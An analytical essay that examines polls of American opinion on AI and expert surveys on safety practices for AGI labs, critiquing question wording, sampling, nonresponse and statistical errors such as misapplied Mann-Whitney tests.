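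Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) shows both the use and the limits of this approach. The Democratic polling firm asked six questions about job losses and wages, and the share of people who were concerned ranged from 52% to 79%. An index would smooth out oddities such as the one in the two lowest figures. Although 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job at all. As with extinction, naming a cause seems to have raised the figure, even though the broader question also covers job losses caused by AI. But all six questions measured concern and none measured hope, so an index would keep that slant. It would also hide how much less people worried about their own households than about the government's lack of a plan.

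Text that comes before a question can also influence the answer. Zhang and Dafoe first defined AI and gave respondents five examples, picked at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. The random selection stopped any one example from dominating the overall result, but seeing useful applications may still have made AI more appealing. In a 2023 poll, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could easily have made it less appealing.

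### Three ways to ask about policy

In 2023, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov then asked Americans about the idea using three different wordings, and found 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition. One wording mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, worried that details like this pushed people to agree. Its own version, in April 2023, said that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, and opposition was higher, at 25%.

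Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the drop. However, one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause, with 21% opposed. The difference might instead come from the number of signatories or from who took part, since Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific. Its poll also found 70% support for a federal agency to regulate AI, while Monmouth had found 55% with a very similar question. Rethink Priorities hoped to inform advocacy on AI risk, so it had no obvious interest in finding less support for a pause. Neither its poll nor YouGov's shows what supporters would choose if offered something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

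*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a much more elaborate survey. Its 1,202 respondents, drawn from opt-in panels, read several pages about AI and a proposal to require tests of AI programs before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. According to the survey's summary, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from both sides reviewed the material. At the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

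Between 77% and 84% of people found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. In the first pair of arguments, the figures were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% found both sides convincing. Some of this overlap may be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents, but a thoughtful person can also see merit in both sides. A pollster who had asked only about the argument that officials would build their own biases into the tests could have reported that 69% found the case against testing convincing.

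The design had weaknesses too. A supporting argument always came first and an opposing one always came last, so it is unclear which side the order helped. More seriously, the supposedly neutral background compared the tests to those for new drugs, a comparison that one of the opposing arguments rejected. No group answered without seeing the arguments, so their effect is unknown. Finally, only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least 9% of respondents must have favored a proposal they considered barely tolerable or worse. The result is better evidence of what people might accept after a balanced debate than of what they think now.

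In March 2026, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people which of two goals should be the government's more important priority. One was to fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give companies incentives to innovate "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if this let them "profit while eliminating jobs". Fifty-eight percent chose the first goal, 20% chose the second, and 22% were not sure.

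*Polling as Propaganda*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), attacks such questions as "false and tendentious dichotomies". ITIF is a think tank that has argued against precautionary rules for AI, and it used the article to promote its own plan for displaced workers. Its main objection, that the question presupposes a "zero-sum conflict between workers and tech companies", is largely right. Someone might want help for workers without limits on profits, or innovation without job losses, and the result can't show which part of each package attracted people. But ITIF goes too far in saying that the result reveals nothing about what people want. Policies do involve trade-offs, and even Trump voters chose the first package by 50% to 24%. ITIF also omitted the words about outcompeting the world when it quoted the question, which made the second option look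 less attractive than it was.

ITIF's other objections are mixed. It complains that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy and then treated the 64% who agreed as confirmation. But the 64% came from a separate survey in December 2025, and the phrase about stacking the deck comes from the report's commentary, not from that survey question. ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried a balanced result, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the alarming figure that ITIF accuses Blue Rose of leading with. The slide also includes a question that ITIF doesn't mention, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

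ITIF's criticism is stronger for the last part of Blue Rose's report, which measures how much political videos raise support for Democrats. One script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and Blue Rose gives no source. Testing the script shows whether the claim wins votes, not whether it is true or whether people already believed it. Blue Rose's partisan purpose is a reason to read its questions closely, but it also needs accurate results to advise campaigns, even if it has less reason to publish the inconvenient ones.

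Other groups then exaggerated the finding further. Respondents had compared helping displaced workers with only one alternative for managing AI, but Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* states that 58% of voters think it should be the government's "top priority". In the same report, Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

### What survives rewording

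A result that holds across many wordings is stronger evidence than any one poll, because different questions are unlikely to all skew answers in the same direction by accident. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. The questions varied, including whether people were concerned or excited about AI and whether it would do more harm or good, but in every survey more people were negative than positive.

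The percentages varied much more. The table pairs similar questions that left different numbers of people in the middle or without an opinion.

| Survey and question | Positive | Negative | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, good or harm | 9% | 41% | 50% |
| Rethink Priorities, good or harm | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Blue Rose Research, long-term impact on society | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Blue Rose Research, future development of AI | 44% | 41% | 15% |
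| Pew, excited or concerned | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, good or harm | 34% | 55% | 11% |

In each pair, the positive share rises by at least 25 points when fewer people are in the last column, while the negative share changes by 10 points or less. Middle answers seem to attract mostly people who would otherwise have leaned positive. This is only a plausible pattern, because the pairs also differ in things like their samples and dates. But it would explain why concerned Americans outnumber excited ones by almost 6 to 1 in Pew's survey, while pessimists lead by only 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's. Either survey supports the claim that more Americans are negative than positive about AI. But it would be misleading to cite Pew's 9% as the share who see any good in AI, because 37% chose the middle answer.

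Surveys do not all agree on whether pessimists outnumber optimists. Rethink Priorities found more optimists in 2023, as did Blue Rose on one of its two questions. Both organizations used online panels of the kind that Roser excluded, and the Rethink Priorities result is more than three years old. Roser's conclusion therefore holds for good recent surveys, but his title, *No matter how you ask*, is a little too strong.

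Changes in wording can also distort trends. In 2021, when Pew first asked whether AI made people more concerned or more excited, about twice as many said concerned as excited. That question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognizing speech and pictures. Pew later dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Opinion of AI probably did worsen, since Quinnipiac also reported a decline between 2025 and 2026, but some of the change since 2021 may come from the new wording.

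## The 2023 GovAI expert survey and what its consensus shows

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked a hand-picked group of experts what AGI labs should do to reduce risk. They first chose sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society, and a mixed category that included government and consulting firms), then organizations within each sector, then experts within each organization, and finally added individuals from outside those organizations. They judged expertise mainly by publications and roles, but also considered who was available and willing to take part.

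Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered, a response rate of 55%. The rates in the surveys of Müller and Bostrom, Zhang and colleagues, Pew and Field ranged from 10% to 31%. The higher rate may be partly because people tend to answer someone they know, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably leaned towards experts known to them.

Respondents rated 50 statements beginning "AGI labs should" on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory, and 36 to 39 people answered each of the 20 optional ones. The statements came from practices that labs already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or at most 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

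On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents (98%). They included assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

| AGI labs should... | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither or don't know | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
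| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.90 |
| Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% | 4% | 1.61 |
| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 57% | 6% | 37% | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 73% | 10% | 18% | 0.90 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinize models before deployment | 59% | 15% | 26% | 0.72 |
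| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 16% | 27% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 13% | 45% | 0.44 |

Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, though more respondents agreed with it (16) than disagreed (5). Schuett and colleagues reported that respondents from labs agreed most, with a mean score of 1.54, followed by civil society at 1.36 and academia at 1.16.

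### How far the agreement extends

The survey holds up well under the worst-case assumption about nonresponse, which is that all 41 non-respondents would have disagreed with every statement. Under that assumption, a statement that 50 respondents agreed with still has the support of 54% of the 92 people invited. Sixteen of the 50 statements, including the one about pausing development, keep majority support among everyone invited. None of the optional statements could, because fewer than half of the people invited answered them.

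This guarantee applies only to the people on the list. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two reviewers assess the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein report that both rated it highly and that one evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest (*Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The first reviewer's main concern was that safety-minded people were over-represented (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025).

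Schuett and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that their list leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and suggested that later surveys include experts in fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. They also argued that the 92 people on it included a large share of the leading experts in a small field. That is a good defense if the field is AGI safety, but a poor one if "leading experts" should include people who think AGI is the wrong thing to worry about. Such people might object to the term "AGI lab", much as Dreyfus objected to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

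The sample also leaned towards the companies that the statements were about. Twenty-five of the 51 respondents, or 49%, worked at an AGI lab. The paper's appendix gives 43.9%, but that is the labs' share of all 57 answers, as respondents could choose more than one sector. Nobody reported working in government. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 were from Google DeepMind, one was from Anthropic, one was from GovAI itself, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The 18 unnamed respondents may have been more varied, but at least 11 of the 25 lab respondents were from Google DeepMind.

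The confidence intervals in the paper cannot correct for any of this. For third-party audits, the mean score was 1.80 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.66 to 1.94. Like a margin of error, such an interval assumes a random sample, and no one drew one here. Someone could treat the 92 invitees as the population and assume that chance decided who answered. The interval should then be narrower, because the sample contains more than half of the population. The usual correction multiplies its width by

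√((N − n) / (N − 1)) = √((92 − 51) / (92 − 1)) ≈ 0.67

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of respondents. Applying the interval to AGI experts in general requires assuming that names picked by hand are like names drawn at random. The intervals still roughly indicate how much the respondents differed from each other.

### The comparison between sectors

*New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for GovAI's website, reports that "experts closest to the technology show the highest average agreement". The statistics behind this result have serious problems. The result appeals to anyone who wants to regulate the labs, since it suggests that lab staff would welcome the rules.

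The team compared the sectors with a Mann-Whitney U test. This takes every pair of one member from each group and counts the pairs in which the first member scored higher, with ties counting as half. That count, U, can't be larger than the number of pairs, which is 25 × 13 = 325 for 25 people from labs and 13 from academia, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The team must have compared individual ratings instead of people, as if each person's 50 or so answers came from 50 different people.

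This makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because someone who strongly agrees with one statement is more likely to strongly agree with the next. If each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of ratings is effectively divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The respondents gave 2,285 ratings, or about 45 each. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size would be smaller by a factor of 9.8, equivalent to about 233 independent ratings. The actual correlation is unknown, but the reported p-value of less than 0.001 was calculated as if it were zero. Comparing one average per person would have been a sounder test.

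The reported U for the comparison of labs and civil society, 1,106,715, is also too large for the groups described. U can't exceed the number of pairs of ratings, which would be 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 even if all 25 lab respondents and all 13 civil society respondents had rated every statement. With 25 lab respondents, the reported figure would require at least 18 people from civil society. The appendix lists 6 from think tanks and 7 from nonprofits, and one of its tables counts only 11 in total. Either the figure is wrong or the test used different groups from those described. Outsiders can't rerun the test, because the team withheld data on respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity.

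The reported sector averages don't match the paper's tables either. Averaging each sector's mean scores in the appendix across all 50 statements gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, so labs no longer lead. Giving more weight to the statements that more people answered would not explain the reported 1.16 for academia. It would raise academia's average, because academics scored the compulsory statements higher than the optional ones. The claim that lab staff agreed most is not safe to cite until someone explains the discrepancy.

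Differences on particular statements may be more informative. Respondents from labs gave a mean score of 0.55 to notifying a state actor before deployment, compared with 1.45 in academia and 1.00 in civil society. They were also less supportive of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.36, against 1.91 in both other groups), but much more supportive of scrutiny by researchers from other labs (1.22, against 0.33 and 0.17). None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 50 statements some gaps will always appear by chance. If they are real, they matter more to a regulator than the overall average, because they concern practices that would involve the government or stop a project.

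### Agreement in principle

The reviewers also criticized the statements for not asking respondents to weigh trade-offs. Respondents could support audits without considering whether they would still do so if audits seriously delayed a product. The reviewers also found many statements hard to oppose because they contained a word that let people supply their own standard, as in "appropriate" safety restrictions or "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities.

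Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but called this "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find out which ideas had broad support so that others could work out the details. The results are well suited to setting a research agenda but less helpful to a legislator, because people who agree on a vague principle may disagree about the details that a law has to settle. The statements also did not specify when labs should act. The team noted that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of a time when AGI was close.

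The survey provides some evidence that agreement falls as statements become more specific. "Appropriate safety restrictions" had a mean score of 1.80. Deploying models in stages scored 1.33, and offering powerful models only through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy of it, scored 1.19, even though the statement was only that labs should "strongly consider" this. Schuett and colleagues suggest that these scores were lower because the statements were too general and the right strategy depends on context. This is compatible with their view that abstraction raised agreement elsewhere, because the word "appropriate" leaves room for any exception a respondent can think of, while "in stages" does not.

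All 50 statements favored taking some action, so acquiescence may also have raised the scores. It can't fully explain the high scores, since support ranged from 98% down to 42%.

The second reviewer pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices, so lab staff were partly endorsing what their employers already did or planned. This weakens the survey as evidence that labs would accept change. But it doesn't explain why academics also agreed, and it doesn't apply to every statement. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, yet lab respondents gave that idea a mean score of 1.61.

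A reviewer also doubted that the results could support the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. The survey measured what respondents thought labs should do. To assess what labs were already doing, Schuett and colleagues relied on what the companies had made public, so the conclusion depends on the quality of that information. The conclusion is weakest for enterprise risk management, a system for handling risks across a whole organization. The team urged labs to seriously consider adopting it, although only 29 of 51 respondents agreed and 13 said they didn't know, confusion the team blamed on its own wording.

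These criticisms don't affect the narrowest claim, that most of the people invited supported 16 of the practices in principle. The doubts about who was invited weaken any claim about experts in general, and the lack of trade-offs weakens any claim that experts would support a particular rule.

### A more demanding question about audits

The original statement on audits was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." A version closer to a real rule might be:

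> Before releasing its most capable model, an AGI lab should let an auditor chosen by a government regulator access the model for 30 days. The lab should pay the auditor $5 million and should not release the model until the auditor has reported.

The numbers are illustrative, but with them respondents have to decide whether an audit is worth a month's delay and a large bill. The new version also specifies who picks the auditor, so someone who trusts independent experts but not governments could agree with the original and reject this one.

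If agreement fell from 98% to 60%, researchers would not know which detail had put people off. They could see how support falls as the delay grows by asking respondents for the longest delay they would accept, from none to six months. They could also run a survey experiment in which half the experts read that the regulator chooses the auditor and the other half read that the lab does. Random assignment would make a confidence interval meaningful even in a hand-picked sample, because chance would decide who saw which version. But with 51 people, if about half agreed overall, only a difference of more than about 27 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. Showing each expert several versions would make better use of the small sample.

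### The survey on systemic risks

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, addressed some of these weaknesses. They asked experts how far 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. They also asked respondents to pick the ten measures that would work best together and invited them to give reasons. Dreksler was an author of both surveys. Three of the 2024 paper's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

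Support for audits was high but no longer almost unanimous. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. These figures, compared with the earlier 98%, show that it is easier to agree that labs should do something than that it would work. They don't show that experts had changed their minds, because a person can believe that labs should commission audits and still doubt that audits do much about bias. The new sample also included more specialists in subjects such as democracy and discrimination.

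These figures may still be too high. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and a capable regulator would supervise them. This sensibly separated a measure's value from the difficulty of carrying it out, but it left out the costs and failures that a real rule would face. The claim that at least 91% of experts considered every measure technically feasible also needs care, because respondents could mark a measure "not feasible" and the figure seems to count everyone who did not, including people who had never thought about it.

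Asking respondents to choose ten measures distinguished the measures better than the ratings did. Almost two-thirds of respondents included audits. Giving approved researchers access to models did worse here than when respondents rated it by itself, so many apparently liked the idea but fewer would prioritize it. The paper's summary highlights three measures that more than 40% of respondents chose. That threshold is low, since respondents picking 10 of the 27 measures at random would include each one 37% of the time.

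The written reasons show that agreement depended on how audits and risk assessments would be done and who would do them. Supporters of audits worried about the lack of standard methods and about whether auditors would be independent and competent. Several experts said that the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who carries it out, because a company that wants to release a model has a conflict of interest. In 2023, 98% of respondents had agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, but the statement did not mention independence.

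In other ways the second survey was weaker. Only 76 of the 303 people invited (25%) responded. Even if 87% of respondents agreed with a statement, as few as 22% of everyone invited could have agreed with it. People from industry were especially unlikely to respond. About 6 of the 52 invited took part, compared with about 30 of 103 from nonprofits, so the survey provides little evidence about how companies see these measures.

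The second survey is also not an independent check on the first. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as a source for more than half of their measures, and one of their criteria for including a measure was that experts had recommended it for similar risks. They then refined a longer list using effectiveness ratings from 15 attendees at an AI safety conference. A list made this way is likely to win approval. Still, it included at least one idea missing from the 2023 statements. A respondent to the first survey had suggested protecting whistleblowers, and between 66% and 75% of respondents to the second thought this would be effective.

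Neither survey asked people to reconsider their answers after hearing from others. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* does this by feeding selected comments from one round into the next. Repeated rounds could show whether disagreement over audits comes from a misunderstanding, which discussion might clear up, or from different values. But people may move towards the majority merely to fit in. The organizers also gain influence because they choose which comments everyone sees. Transpolitica plans to select them for quality.

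### How people have used the results

Schuett and colleagues hoped that labs would use the survey's list to look for gaps in their own practices, and that it would inform the EU's AI Act, British and American regulation, and technical standards. They described a path in which companies try out practices, some become best practices, standards bodies adopt these, and legislators write them into law. They meant the survey mainly to help with the second step, establishing best practices.

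The survey's clearest influence so far has been on other research. Uuk and colleagues drew measures from it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, cites it. An effect on law would be harder to establish. Some of the practices were already in use or under discussion in 2023, so a later rule requiring them may not have resulted from the survey.

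Researchers have also begun to fill in the details that the statements left out, as Schuett and colleagues had called for. GovAI reports that in 2025 its staff developed frameworks for outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers third-party assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies.

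A broader survey might find much less agreement. None of the 33 named respondents to the 2023 survey listed a Chinese institution. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which methods would best address each one. Its authors expect many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though they hope for some unexpected agreement.
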